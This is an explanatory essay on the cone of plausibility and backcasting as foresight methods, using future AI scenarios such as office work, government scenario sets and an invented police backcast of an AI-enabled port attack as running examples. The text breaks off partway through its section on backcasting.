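# The Cone of Plausibility and Backcasting: Two Foresight Methods Applied to the Future of AI

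## Forecasts, scenarios and the two methods

The cone of plausibility and backcasting are methods of foresight, the organised study of how the future may turn out and what people can do about it. An analyst using the cone of plausibility starts from present trends, makes assumptions about how each will develop, and works forward to several futures. An analyst using backcasting starts with a future outcome, wanted or feared, and works back to the events and decisions that would have to come before it. Both methods came from other fields. Charles Taylor described a "cone of plausibility" for the US Army War College in 1990, and John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982.

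People can ask about AI's effect on office work in three ways. An investor may want to know how much of today's office work AI systems will do in 2030, and needs an estimate with a probability attached. A company planning its next headquarters may want to know what could happen to office work by then and what would cause each outcome, so it needs a set of contrasting futures. A labour ministry may start from a result and ask how the country could reach 2030 with AI in wide use and unemployment no higher than now, or how it could avoid mass unemployment among clerks. It needs a dated list of things that have to happen.

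### Three types of scenario

Börjeson and colleagues' *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) built a widely used classification on these three questions. Predictive scenarios are for users who need to know what will happen, explorative scenarios for those who need to know what can happen, and normative scenarios for those who need to know how to reach a given target. FoAM's *scenario methods* lists the two branches of each type.

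The predictive branches are forecasts and what-if studies. In a what-if study, the analyst works out the likely results of a specified event, such as a sudden fall in the price of computing.

Explorative scenarios usually come in sets of widely different futures, which organisations use to prepare for more than one outcome. They divide into external scenarios, which concern forces outside the user's control, and strategic scenarios, which include the user's own choices. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British officials, is almost purely external. It leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

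Normative scenarios are called preserving if they reach the target within existing social and economic structures, and transforming if they require new ones. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, describe a version of backcasting with an early check on whether the goal looks reachable without structural change, in which case ordinary planning is enough.

The cone of plausibility belongs to the explorative type. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management APP* (2025), guidance for police analysts in England and Wales, presents it as a way to generate a range of plausible scenarios for a subject after a given time. The cone's baseline scenario is near the predictive type because it looks like a forecast, but the analyst who draws it need not think it likely. In the diagram in the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2024), the baseline is a line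 through the middle that marks what happens "if current trends continue", and other plausible futures spread out on either side as the cone widens.

Backcasting belongs to the normative type, which Kishita and colleagues describe as covering how people might meet a goal, whatever anyone thinks of the goal itself. They point out that a backcast can start from an undesirable endpoint as well as a desirable one, although the word "normative" can wrongly suggest that the analyst approves of the outcome. Robinson's own definition was narrower and referred to "how desirable futures can be attained".

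Security analysts often use the method on outcomes they fear. In the College of Policing's version, the analyst chooses a specific outcome and a date, lists what the outcome requires, and plots a timeline of plausible events leading up to it. This produces a list of precursor events, warning signs and early points at which someone could intervene. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) describes a similar military procedure, which researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University have used. Small groups each write a story about one person living through a threat ten years ahead. They then work out how people could disrupt the threat before then, and which events would show that it was approaching. AI was among the subjects of the researchers' 2017 workshop, which had 47 participants. One group imagined a billionaire who moves his AI research team to a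 university in the Middle East, where the team learns in 2027 that the host nation is using the team's system.

An analyst working back from a wanted outcome needs only one workable route to show that people could get there. Blocking one route to a feared outcome may achieve little, because other routes can lead to it, so the analyst has to look for steps that many routes share.

### Forecasts and scenarios

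A forecast states how likely a future event or value is. A scenario describes one possible future and how it comes about, without claiming that it will happen. Not all writers separate the two this way. Börjeson and colleagues deliberately let "scenario" cover predictive work too, because many practitioners use the word that way, but they note that the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, compared thirteen classifications of scenarios and found that the field had not settled on any one of them. Most treated a scenario as a succession of events through time, not as an isolated picture of the end.

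The difference between forecasts and scenarios matters most when someone wants to check the work afterwards. If a forecaster gives many events an 80 percent chance, about four in five should occur, and anyone can check this by counting. Nobody can score a single scenario this way, because its writer never claimed it would happen. Readers can still ask whether the set of scenarios included something like what happened, and whether it led anyone to prepare.

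Most forecasting models project historical trends forward, according to the Government Office for Science's toolkit. Users can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model still rests on a fixed view of how the system works. This is a weakness over long periods because all three results may be wrong if the system changes. Scenario writers try to allow for such changes.

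Many scenario writers also decline to give probabilities. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of the scope of its AI scenarios, arguing that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown, neither more data nor more calculation will settle the matter. Its findings still include a forecast, that AI systems in 2030 "will likely operate even more autonomously". An official with a limited budget also has to weigh the scenarios. Spending nine-tenths of the money on preparing for one of them implies a judgement about how likely or how serious it is, even if nobody writes down a figure.

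### Possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures

This literature repeatedly uses four adjectives that people don't clearly distinguish in everyday speech. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) gives each a distinct meaning.

- A *possible* future is one that might happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. Developers might one day be able to prove, before release, that a general-purpose AI system will never act against its operators' intentions.
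- A *plausible* future is one that could happen given how people now understand the world to work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the law firm Wiggin quotes, treats it as plausible that AI progress slows or levels off before 2030, for example through shortages of data or energy.
- A *probable* future is one that people think likely, usually because of present trends. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies still to dominate the most advanced AI development towards 2030.
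- A *preferable* future is one that someone thinks ought to happen. Many people would choose the office's "Augmented Growth" scenario, in which humans stay involved in most tasks, new kinds of job appear and the economy booms.

The first three classes are nested, since every probable future is also plausible and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures don't follow this nesting, because people can want things that are likely, unlikely or out of reach. Voros adds a shadow class of futures that people think should never be allowed to happen, and the security analyst's backcast starts from one of these.

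Contradictory futures can all be plausible. According to the same safety report, progress could also plausibly continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) likewise set out four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Calling any of these futures plausible means only that present knowledge does not rule it out.

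All four labels are people's judgements at a particular time, and they change. Voros's standard example is the first Moon landing, an idea that went from preposterous through most of the other classes before it happened. "Probable" is the most disputed label. In a comment beneath Voros's essay, John Verdon objected that a probability makes sense only if the range of outcomes is known beforehand, as with a die. Forecasters commonly reply that a probability can also express a degree of belief, and that we can judge from a long enough record whether to trust a person's beliefs.

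### The working vocabulary

The table lists the terms that both methods use, with examples about AI and office work. The examples' dates and figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A trend or force that shapes how the subject develops | Firms' adoption of AI systems |
| Assumption | A statement of how a driver will behave over the period | Adoption doubles by 2030 |
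| Critical uncertainty | A driver that matters greatly and whose course is hard to foresee | How far AI replaces clerks instead of assisting them |
| Baseline scenario | The future that follows if the analyst's main assumptions hold | Clerical employment shrinks slowly as people retire |
| Wild card | A disruptive event that people judge implausible today and that would overturn the scenarios | Every major government bans AI from offices in the same month |
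| End state | The condition of the world at the date on which a scenario or backcast is fixed | In December 2030 AI does half of today's clerical work, and unemployment is 5 percent |
| Pathway | A dated sequence of events joining the present to an end state | Retraining law in 2027, courses in 2028, most displaced clerks in new jobs by 2030 |
| Milestone | An event that must have happened by a given date for a pathway to stay open | The first courses open by September 2028 |
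| Indicator | Something observable that shows which pathway events are following | The unemployment rate among clerical workers |
| Threshold | A level of an indicator at which a response must already be in place | At 10 percent, extra income support must already be reaching people |
| Trigger level | The lower level at which work on that response must begin | At 6 percent, the ministry starts to set up the support |

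People easily confuse drivers with assumptions. "Adoption of AI by firms" is a driver, and "adoption doubles by 2030" is an assumption about it. An analyst who keeps the two separate can build a second future from the same drivers by assuming instead that adoption stalls.

A milestone is a step in the pathway, which closes if the step doesn't happen in time, while an indicator is only a sign that someone has to watch. The gap between the threshold and the trigger level depends on how long the response takes. If the ministry needs eighteen months to set up income support, and unemployment among clerks could rise by four percentage points in that time, work has to start when unemployment reaches 6 percent for payments to be ready by 10 percent.

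### Why analysts use these methods on AI

AI changes quickly by the standards of public policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that this length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office's own scenarios also became outdated quickly. It developed a first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

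Laws and institutions take longer. A British plan for self-driving vehicles, reproduced in the Government Office for Science's toolkit, began with the Law Commission's final recommendations in January 2022. Primary legislation was to follow in 2022 and 2023 and secondary legislation from 2024, with a complete framework in place in 2025. The plan allowed about three years for one use of AI. A government that waits for clear proof of a problem before starting such a process may finish long after the technology has moved on. Backcasting addresses this because the analyst counts back from the date a measure has to be working.

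Precedents are also scarce. Earlier technologies such as electricity offer partial comparisons, but no economy has lived for decades with machines that match most people at most mental tasks, so forecasters have no record from which to calculate how employers, voters or rival states will behave. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, summarising the International AI Safety Report, notes that capabilities are also advancing faster than evidence about harms and effective safeguards. These are good reasons to look for an alternative to extrapolation, but they do not establish that the cone or backcasting provides one.

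The evidence on that point comes from reports of AI exercises, controlled experiments, comparisons of old scenarios with later events, and studies of whether exercises changed decisions. Reports of exercises can show what participants did and concluded, but only the other three can test whether the method improved their foresight or decisions.

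## How the cone of plausibility works

Two related procedures share the name "cone of plausibility". The US Army War College published the original in 1988 for long-range military planning, and intelligence and police analysts now use a shorter version. Only the shorter version includes a baseline scenario among its futures.

### The original method

In November 1986 the US Army's Chief of Staff ordered a study of where the Army should station its forces up to 2020. The planners needed descriptions of the world they might face in 2020. Charles Taylor wrote four in *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (1988), which also presented the cone as a way to build them. He credits the idea of the cone to two Army officers, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney. Taylor turned the cone into a classroom exercise in *Creating Strategic Visions* (1990) and revised the scenarios after the Soviet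 Union collapsed in *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (1993).

The cone stands on its narrow end, with today at the bottom and time running upwards. It widens because people know less about later years, so more futures remain plausible. The planner cuts across the cone with a flat "planning focus plane" at chosen years, which for Taylor were 2005 and 2020. Each scenario is a line rising from today, and the point where it crosses a plane represents a description of the world in that year.

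A scenario belongs inside the cone if a believable chain of causes connects it to the present. To test this, the planner traces the scenario's trends and events back from 2020 through 2005 to the 1990s, then forward again. In one scenario, environmentalists in Congress have forced many of the remaining US military bases to close by 2020. The planner would trace this back to an earlier round of closures around 2005 and to conditions in the 1990s that could have led to that round, then work forward to check whether each step gives a reason for the next. The backward pass resembles backcasting, but the planner uses it to check an end state that forward reasoning has already produced.

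In the classroom version, Taylor added a second cone below the first, opening downwards into a range of plausible pasts. Each student chose one trend, researched it for several weeks and projected its consequences 15 years ahead. The other students then criticised the projection. Students weren't meant to extrapolate in straight lines, because trends can split, merge or die out, and a dominant trend can change the course of weaker ones.

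Taylor states that the cone does not make a forecast more accurate. In his view, tracking makes the scenarios more valid and believable. Tracking is useful if it exposes weak reasoning, but it also risks leading a planner to trust a scenario more without any better reason to expect it.

Wild cards lie outside the cone by definition. The 1988 diagram has four: a major war, a major natural disaster, a worldwide depression and "USSR becomes a democracy". If a wild card occurs, it enters the cone and overwhelms the other drivers. Planners then have to suspend the scenarios until they can establish a new starting point and choose new drivers.

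Taylor also excluded such events through his background assumptions. The 1993 scenarios take place in a world with no war between major powers, no global economic collapse and no catastrophe that rearranges the nations. They also exclude any technological breakthrough that would let one nation intimidate all the others. An analyst applying the method to advanced AI would have to reconsider that last exclusion, because one of the outcomes people fear is that one country will gain a decisive lead.

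### Four drivers and four scenarios

Taylor wrote each scenario in three lengths. He began with four one-sentence statements, one for each driver, and the Army's planners drafted a response to them. He then ranked the statements by influence, expanded them to a page or two, and finally wrote a full chapter. The planners revised their responses as he went. He wanted a futurist to write the scenarios because planners who design their own often produce worlds that suit their existing goals.

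The table condenses the driver statements from the 1993 edition.

| Driver | ALPHA: US isolationist | BRAVO: US world peacekeeper | CHARLIE: neonationalism | DELTA: muted multipolar world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of US national leaders | Welfare | Defence | Defence | Welfare |
| Industry's capacity for a surge in military production | Inadequate | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Nationalism abroad | Rises and shuts out US forces | Gives way to economic growth, and US forces stay | Rises and shuts out US forces | Gives way to economic growth, and US forces stay |
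| Attitude of US communities to military bases | Hostile | Supportive | Hostile | Hostile |

Four drivers with two states each allow 16 combinations, and Taylor used four of them. He thought that a single scenario amounts to a prediction, two usually become a best case and a worst case, and a third almost always falls in between. He found that with five or more, people struggle to manage the material and start to rank the scenarios by likelihood.

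The rows for industry and communities follow the same pattern. Industry is adequate only in BRAVO, which is also the only scenario where communities support bases. Because the two drivers always change together, a planner cannot separate their effects by comparing the four scenarios. The 1988 edition attached illustrative Army sizes to earlier versions of the scenarios, with 850,000 active soldiers in BRAVO and 225,000 in CHARLIE. The comparison cannot show how much of a gap like this comes from stronger industry and how much from greater community support.

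The other two drivers, national leaders' priorities and nationalism abroad, vary separately, and the scenarios cover all four combinations of them. Industry and communities are favourable only in the scenario where both of these drivers favour the military. As a result, only two pairs of scenarios differ in a single driver. ALPHA and CHARLIE differ in leaders' priorities, and ALPHA and DELTA differ in nationalism abroad.

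It may be realistic for industrial strength and community support to rise and fall together, since a public that wants a strong military might both pay for factories and welcome bases. But a country could also have capable factories and towns that refuse to host soldiers, and none of the four scenarios prepares the Army for that. Taylor claims that the four together mathematically capture any other combination of realistic planning responses. They cannot capture a response to strong industry and hostile towns, because any blend of the four contains equal amounts of industrial strength and community support.

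A different set of four scenarios would break the link between industry and communities, but it still could not separate the effects of all four drivers. Suppose each driver adds or removes a fixed number of soldiers from the Army's total. The planner then has five unknowns, the starting size and the four effects, and needs at least five scenarios to work them out. A planner who wants to stop at four scenarios for clarity has to use fewer drivers or accept that some of their effects will stay mixed together.

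### The version that intelligence analysts use

The College of Policing says analysts can use the cone alone or in a group, and that it gives them a quick structure for a written product. For detailed steps, it refers them to *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, a UK Defence Intelligence guide that the College provides only on a restricted site. Dhami and Önkal, who study how analysts make judgements, give a full public example in slides for an experiment on scenario techniques. Their question was what leaving the European Union in 2017 would mean for the UK by 2020.

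1. *List the drivers.* They chose trade with the EU, trade with other countries, immigration, the UK's influence in the world and economic regulation.
2. *State an assumption for each driver.* Trade with the EU will fall and cost more, and trade with other countries will gradually grow. Immigration and influence will drop significantly, and regulation will become lighter.
3. *Write the baseline scenario that follows.* New trade makes up for part of the loss, and the economy weakens a little. Lighter regulation helps business, the UK loses influence, and lower immigration makes little difference overall.
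4. *Change assumptions to get alternatives.* In one alternative, a free trade deal with the EU and stronger ties elsewhere make the UK prosperous and respected. In the other, the UK trades less with the EU and is too weak to get good deals from anyone else, so the economy suffers.
5. *Add a wild card.* Scotland leaves the UK, takes its oil with it and rejoins the EU.

The analyst then chooses indicators. Dhami and Önkal suggest trade figures, GDP and school capacity as data that could show which future is developing. The College of Policing treats indicators as early warnings, so that whoever commissioned the work can decide in advance what to do if one appears.

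Step 4 is harder than it looks. Immigration falls in the baseline and in both alternatives. In the prosperous future this relieves pressure on public services and wages, while in the poor one it leaves an ageing population. The analysts have therefore kept their assumption that immigration will fall and changed only their view of how it affects the outcome. Regulation appears in the baseline but in neither alternative.

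Dhami and Önkal include a check for this problem in a related technique called "simple scenarios". The analyst draws a grid of drivers against scenarios, and deletes or rewords any driver that does not distinguish one scenario from another. On the same EU question, this led them to replace "immigration" with "effect of low immigration". Users of the cone could add this check with little extra work.

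The wild card is open to question too. About 45 percent of voters in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum chose to leave the UK. Many people would have called another attempt plausible, which would put it inside the cone by Taylor's definition. In the shorter method, the analyst writes out a wild card as an additional future, whereas Taylor recommended leaving disruptive events out of the main set and analysing them separately as contingencies.

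### A line through the middle

Taylor excluded best cases, worst cases and middle-of-the-road scenarios, and he meant none of his four scenarios to be the most or the least likely. In the shorter version, the baseline is the middle scenario, and the alternatives easily become a good outcome and a bad one. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) found this pattern among people they had trained in the method, who wrote an average of three scenarios, which the researchers could describe as a baseline, a best case and a worst case.

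The Government Office for Science also gives the middle of the cone a special place by drawing the current-trends line there. The office uses the diagram to explain futures thinking, and the cone isn't one of the toolkit's twelve tools. Even so, a reader could easily take that line for the expected future and the other futures for departures from it.

The contrast with the original is smaller than it first appears, because Taylor also kept a central forecast. He built his four scenarios on his earlier study, *A World 2010*, which he describes as the baseline for the later work. It projects seven worldwide trends, such as population growth and the spread of weapons, and all four scenarios are variations on the world it describes. Keeping this forecast in the background makes readers less likely to mistake it for one of the scenarios.

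A baseline makes the analysts' main assumptions visible and gives everyone a common point from which to measure change. However, planners may prepare for the baseline and neglect the alternatives. Analysts can reduce that risk by saying whether they think the baseline is likely, because assuming that current trends will continue in order to write a scenario is not evidence that they will.

*Cone of Plausibility*, by Alberta CoLab, a policy design team in the provincial government, describes another use of the diagram. Participants first write their scenarios, using a separate procedure, and then plot how far each one differs from the future that seems probable given current knowledge. The plot helps a group discuss likelihood, but it records only the participants' opinions.

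Voros's futures cone looks similar to the cone of plausibility, but it shows nested classes of future and has no drivers or steps for building a scenario. A War College wild card would fall outside Voros's plausible class but could still be possible. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) groups futures cones, plausibility cones and "cones of possibilities" as variants of one kind of picture, so readers need to check what each diagram's author meant by the edge and the centre.

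### The meaning of "plausible"

Critics can object that "plausible" means only what a group already believes, and Taylor gives them some support. He says scenarios can be judged valid because experts agree on them, or merely because users accept them and find them useful. The outside check on his original scenarios was a two-day seminar at Harvard in October 1987. The participants found the outlines plausible and the method sound, but Taylor was one of the principal participants. In January 1988 he placed a democratic Soviet Union outside the cone, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than four years later.

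Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested how people understand the word "plausible". They gave 264 online participants diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths and UK house prices, along with a recent figure for each. They asked some participants for "probable" high and low values at a later date, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" ones. If "plausible" leads people to consider more possibilities than "probable" does, the plausible range should be clearly wider.

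The ranges for "probable" and "plausible" values differed little. For house prices, starting from £264,244, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable" and £91,000 for "plausible", compared with about £193,000 for "surprising". For Covid deaths, Derbyshire and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between "probable" and "plausible", and "surprising" again produced the widest range.

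The participants had degrees but were not intelligence analysts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes using part of a different scenario method. A wide range isn't necessarily accurate, either. But the result undermines the idea that changing the vocabulary is enough to free people from their expectations. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask for surprising values when changing the assumptions. Some answers would then fall outside the cone as the War College drew it, and alternative scenarios would be harder to distinguish from wild cards.

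Defenders of the cone can reply that a plausible scenario has to come with reasons. Once a planner has written down the steps between 1990 and 2020, an outsider can challenge any of them, which is harder to do with an unexplained opinion. The Harvard seminar also reported that some of the scenarios challenged widely held assumptions about the Army's structure, so the method did more than repeat what its users already thought. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues examine how people can evaluate plausibility separately from probability, consistency and desirability.

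The reply works only if the critics know things that the scenario writers don't. Like-minded people can track a scenario backwards and forwards and agree at every step. The tracking test mainly catches gaps in an argument and does little to reveal a future that nobody in the group proposed.

### Planning without probabilities

The other objection is that scenarios without probabilities may mislead the people who plan with them. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) make this case about AI and national security in *The Rise of the Futurists*, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They use "futurethink" to mean making predictions about new technologies from fictional scenarios. Officials who do this often stop asking how likely an event is and concentrate on how bad it would be. They still judge likelihood implicitly, and several biases distort that judgment.

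One risk is anchoring, in which people fix on a single scenario and judge everything else from there. Montgomery and Nelson warn that this can happen even when planners receive several scenarios. Another risk is that each event a writer adds makes a story more vivid and often more convincing, although it can only make the whole story less likely. Suppose that each of the five assumptions in the EU baseline had an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five were right would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so at least one would probably be wrong.

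Fear adds to the problem, because people tend to ignore how likely a frightening possibility is. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States. Such an attack was very unlikely, but planning for it encouraged the government to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely.

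The War College set has a less obvious form of the same weakness. Taylor encouraged planners to look for what the scenarios have in common and to combine their responses into one plan. Three of the four scenarios have weak industry and hostile communities. A planner could easily mistake that proportion for a probability, but it only reflects which four of the sixteen combinations Taylor chose to write up.

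There are also good reasons not to insist on probabilities, many of which Montgomery and Nelson give themselves. Officials who insist on them often treat small probabilities as zero. Before the September 11 attacks, US agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. New uses of AI in war have no track record from which to calculate the odds. People can also learn from a scenario that never happens. *Dark Winter*, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that US hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden wave of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash.

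Montgomery and Nelson therefore want planners to keep using scenarios, but with more discipline. Planners should spread their attention over many scenarios, state the assumptions behind each, and bring in people who know the technology. They also recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", in which writers avoid heroic assumptions such as machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. However, a planner who applied this rule strictly in 2020 could have rejected the scenarios that came closest to the truth, because developers have since invented important training methods for AI systems.

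The War College's practice suggests a compromise. Taylor refused to rank his scenarios, but the same book rates dozens of separate trends and events by probability. He rates a rise of nationalism "high", meaning a probability of 0.66 or above, so a reader could reasonably infer that ALPHA and CHARLIE, the scenarios in which nationalism rises, are more likely than the others. He also wrote in 1988 that the real future would "more than likely" fall among the scenarios in the cone, which is itself a judgement of probability.

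Analysts can reasonably leave a complete scenario without a probability, since any story with enough detail is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, but they have much less reason to leave its parts without one. An analyst studying office work could give a 70 percent chance that firms will double their use of AI by 2030 and still write a serious scenario in which they don't. Readers would then know which beliefs a plan depends on and could check them later. They could not simply multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a whole scenario, because drivers often influence one another.

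## How backcasting works

### From the Moon programme to energy policy

Working back from a goal is older than the name "backcasting". In the 1960s Erich Jantsch, who studied how organisations forecast technology, distinguished exploratory from normative forecasting. An exploratory forecaster starts from what engineers can already do, while a normative one starts from a goal and works out what engineers would have to develop to reach it. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, give the Apollo space programme as an example. The US government set a goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and engineers worked out which rockets and spacecraft they would need.

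Amory Lovins, a physicist who worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, applied the same reasoning to a whole economy. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two paths the United States could follow over the next fifty years. The "hard" path extended recent trends towards more coal mines and large power stations. The "soft" path, he wrote, "works backward from a strategic goal". That goal was for the country to run almost entirely on renewable energy by 2025.

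This end state shaped Lovins's advice for the 1970s. He favoured heating houses from neighbourhood hot-water tanks, using fossil fuels at first, because solar collectors could later heat the same tanks. He also thought the country had to choose soon, because money and skills committed to large power stations would gradually put the soft path out of reach.

John Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982) proposed backcasting as a method of policy analysis. His *Futures under glass* (1990) extended it to environmental and development problems over periods of 20 to 100 years. In the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve companies, campaigners and citizens in their studies. Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers on backcasting published by the end of 2022.

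### Robinson's steps

Summaries of Robinson's 1990 method differ on how many steps it has. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, list seven. Damsø and colleagues list six, omitting the step on implementation, and Kishita and colleagues say there are seven but name only six. The list below follows Geurs and van Wee's seven steps and uses examples from their study of Dutch transport, which was part of an OECD project.

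1. *Determine the objectives.* The analyst settles the purpose, the scope and the number of scenarios. The Dutch study asked what transport would look like in 2030 if emissions fell by 80 to 90 percent.
2. *Specify goals, constraints and targets.* Carbon dioxide emissions had to be 80 percent below their 1990 level, and emissions of nitrogen oxides 90 percent below.
3. *Describe the present system.* Private car traffic had grown by about 25 percent in the 1990s, although the government had tried to restrain it.
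4. *Specify the exogenous variables.* These are outside conditions that the plan takes as given. The researchers assumed economic growth of 2 to 2.5 percent a year, and they assumed that other OECD countries would meet the same targets.
5. *Carry out the scenario analysis.* The analyst describes the end state and some points along the way, and revises them until they fit together. The Dutch targets required both much better technology and strict changes in behaviour.
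6. *Determine what implementation requires.* The analyst works out which policies would be necessary and how people and institutions would have to respond.
7. *Analyse the impacts.* The analyst compares the social, economic and environmental results with the targets, and goes back to earlier steps if they conflict.

None of these steps requires a dated pathway, which many people would consider the core of the method. Geurs and van Wee criticise Robinson's approach, and most backcasts before their own, for neglecting the years between the start and the target. They estimate that replacing a whole stock of vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years. If all of them had to be clean by 2030, replacement had to begin between 2000 and 2015 at the latest, so the deadline for the slowest kinds had already passed when the article appeared in 2004.

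### When the trend is part of the problem

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg made an influential case for backcasting in 1996. Forecasters extend dominant trends, so they are unlikely to find solutions that break those trends. This matters a great deal when the trends cause the problem. A planner who extends the growth in car traffic in the Netherlands will conclude that the country needs more roads. New roads make driving easier, which helps the forecast come true, and the planner may never consider how people could live with fewer cars.

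Dreborg recommended backcasting for complex, persistent problems that require major change, over a period long enough for deliberate choices to alter the outcome. He thought forecasters rely on causes alone to explain the future, whereas backcasting leaves room for people's intentions. A statistical model of travel can show how drivers responded to past fuel prices, but its data don't cover a country that decides to organise its cities differently.

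He also argued that people should judge a backcast mainly by the options it helps them discover. By this standard, a backcast can succeed even if the end state never arrives. Geurs and van Wee explain this standard using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people get ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream, for example, still has to test it in the laboratory.

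Judging a backcast by whether it produces options suits the early stages of a project but is too lenient later on. Almost any lively meeting produces options, so a fair test would compare them with what the same people would have found by another method. An official who uses a backcast to justify public spending should also have evidence that its steps would work.

### Three procedures and Höjer's test

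Kishita, Höjer and Quist had each developed a procedure with other researchers before they wrote their joint article, which compares the three.

| | Quist | Höjer | Kishita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Analyse the problem, create a vision, work back from it, elaborate the pathway, put the results into practice | Set a goal, analyse it, develop images of a future that meets it, analyse the paths | Set the problem and gather data, create a vision, describe pathways, write detailed scenarios, evaluate them |
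| Main emphasis | Involving the people affected and getting the results used | Showing what a future that meets the goal could require | Developing both a vision and pathways |
| Typical tools | Workshops, and an analysis of what must change, how, and who must act | Detailed studies of areas critical to the goal | Workshops, logic trees, roadmaps and simulation models |

All three procedures begin with a goal, describe a future that meets it and then explore how to get there. Only Quist's makes implementation a separate step.

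In Höjer's procedure, the analyst asks whether people could reach the goal without structural change. If they could, ordinary planning is enough and the exercise can end there. In 2000 Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson suggested comparing the goal with the most reliable forecasts available, so backcasting depends on forecasting to establish that it is needed. The test also saves effort. For example, an agency that only needs a larger budget would gain little from imagining the world in 2050.

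Dutch carbon dioxide emissions from transport rose by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2000, while the target was an 80 percent reduction by 2030. Simply extending that trend would not meet the target.

Nitrogen oxides are a harder case, because the result of the test depends on how the analyst extends the trend. Emissions fell by 24 percent in the same decade, and the target was a 90 percent cut. If they kept falling by the same amount each decade, the total cut by 2030 would be 96 percent, and ordinary planning would be enough. If they kept falling by the same proportion, the cut would be 1 − 0.76⁴, or only 67 percent, which is short of the target.

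A shortfall doesn't prove that structural change is necessary. Stricter exhaust standards might close the gap for nitrogen oxides while people go on driving as before. The analyst therefore needs to say which structure would have to change. A labour ministry worried about clerks might need only a retraining budget if most of the surplus clerks will retire by 2030. If jobs disappear much faster than clerks retire, the ministry may face the structural question of how far people's incomes should depend on employment.

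### Choosing a design

Kishita and colleagues admit that readers learn little from the label "backcasting study". They propose a framework of four questions, divided into 14 items, for designing a study or describing an existing one.

- *When* is backcasting used? This covers the goal, the purpose of the project, the time horizon, the scale, the subject and the people involved.
- *Which* type is it? A study can concentrate on what reaching the goal would look like or on the path to it. It can involve outsiders or only researchers, and it can use numbers, descriptions or both.
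- *How* do people carry it out? This covers the steps and tools.
- *What* comes of it? Results include the visions and pathways, what participants learn, and any later change in behaviour or decisions.

Two Japanese projects in the article both set carbon dioxide targets for 2050 but differ widely on these points. In the first, researchers alone used simulation to look for technologically feasible ways to cut Japan's emissions by 80 percent, and produced graphs of emissions and costs. In the second, citizens and policymakers helped develop visions of a city with emissions 75 percent lower, which the researchers presented as stories and illustrations. Readers need to check the assumptions of the model in the first project and find out who took part in the second and how much influence they had.

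The framework has had little testing. Kishita and colleagues based it on their own three procedures and applied it to five existing projects, all about energy, climate, transport or consumption. They had not yet used it to design a new project.

### Working back from a feared event

The College of Policing's *Analytical techniques* (2013) recommends backcasting for closed (yes-or-no) questions about the future. It describes the method as a way to evaluate scenarios, so an analyst could use the cone to find a worrying future and then work back from it.

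Suppose a police analyst asks whether, before the end of 2028, criminals will use an AI system to close a large British port for a week. This example is invented but follows the College's procedure.

1. *Fix the outcome and the date.* No ship loads or unloads for seven days in a row, because of an attack that an AI system carries out, before 31 December 2028.
2. *List what is essential.* The criminals need an AI system capable of the attack and a way into the port's computer network. The port must also be unable to work without its network for seven days.
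3. *Plot a timeline.* In February 2028 a gang adapts a freely available AI model. In June it steals a contractor's password, and in September the AI system spreads through the network. In October it disables the cranes, and the port's backups fail.
4. *Identify warning indicators and points of intervention.* A rise in stolen contractor passwords would be a warning. The port could require a second proof of identity at login, or practise running the cranes by hand.

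The College calls the items in step 2 "key assumptions". Unlike the assumptions in a cone, these are conditions that are supposedly necessary for the event to happen.

This procedure may not count as backcasting under Kishita and colleagues' definition. They accept undesirable end states, but only count outcomes that require structural change, which a criminal attack on a port does not. They acknowledge that other people use the word for the backward-looking step alone, which is how the police use it.

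### Essential conditions and single stories

The College's instructions start with what is "essential" for an event, then move to a timeline of "plausible" events that would lead to it. The essential conditions are necessary, meaning that the event cannot happen without them. The timeline describes one set of events that would together be sufficient to bring it about, and most of the timeline's details could change without changing the outcome.

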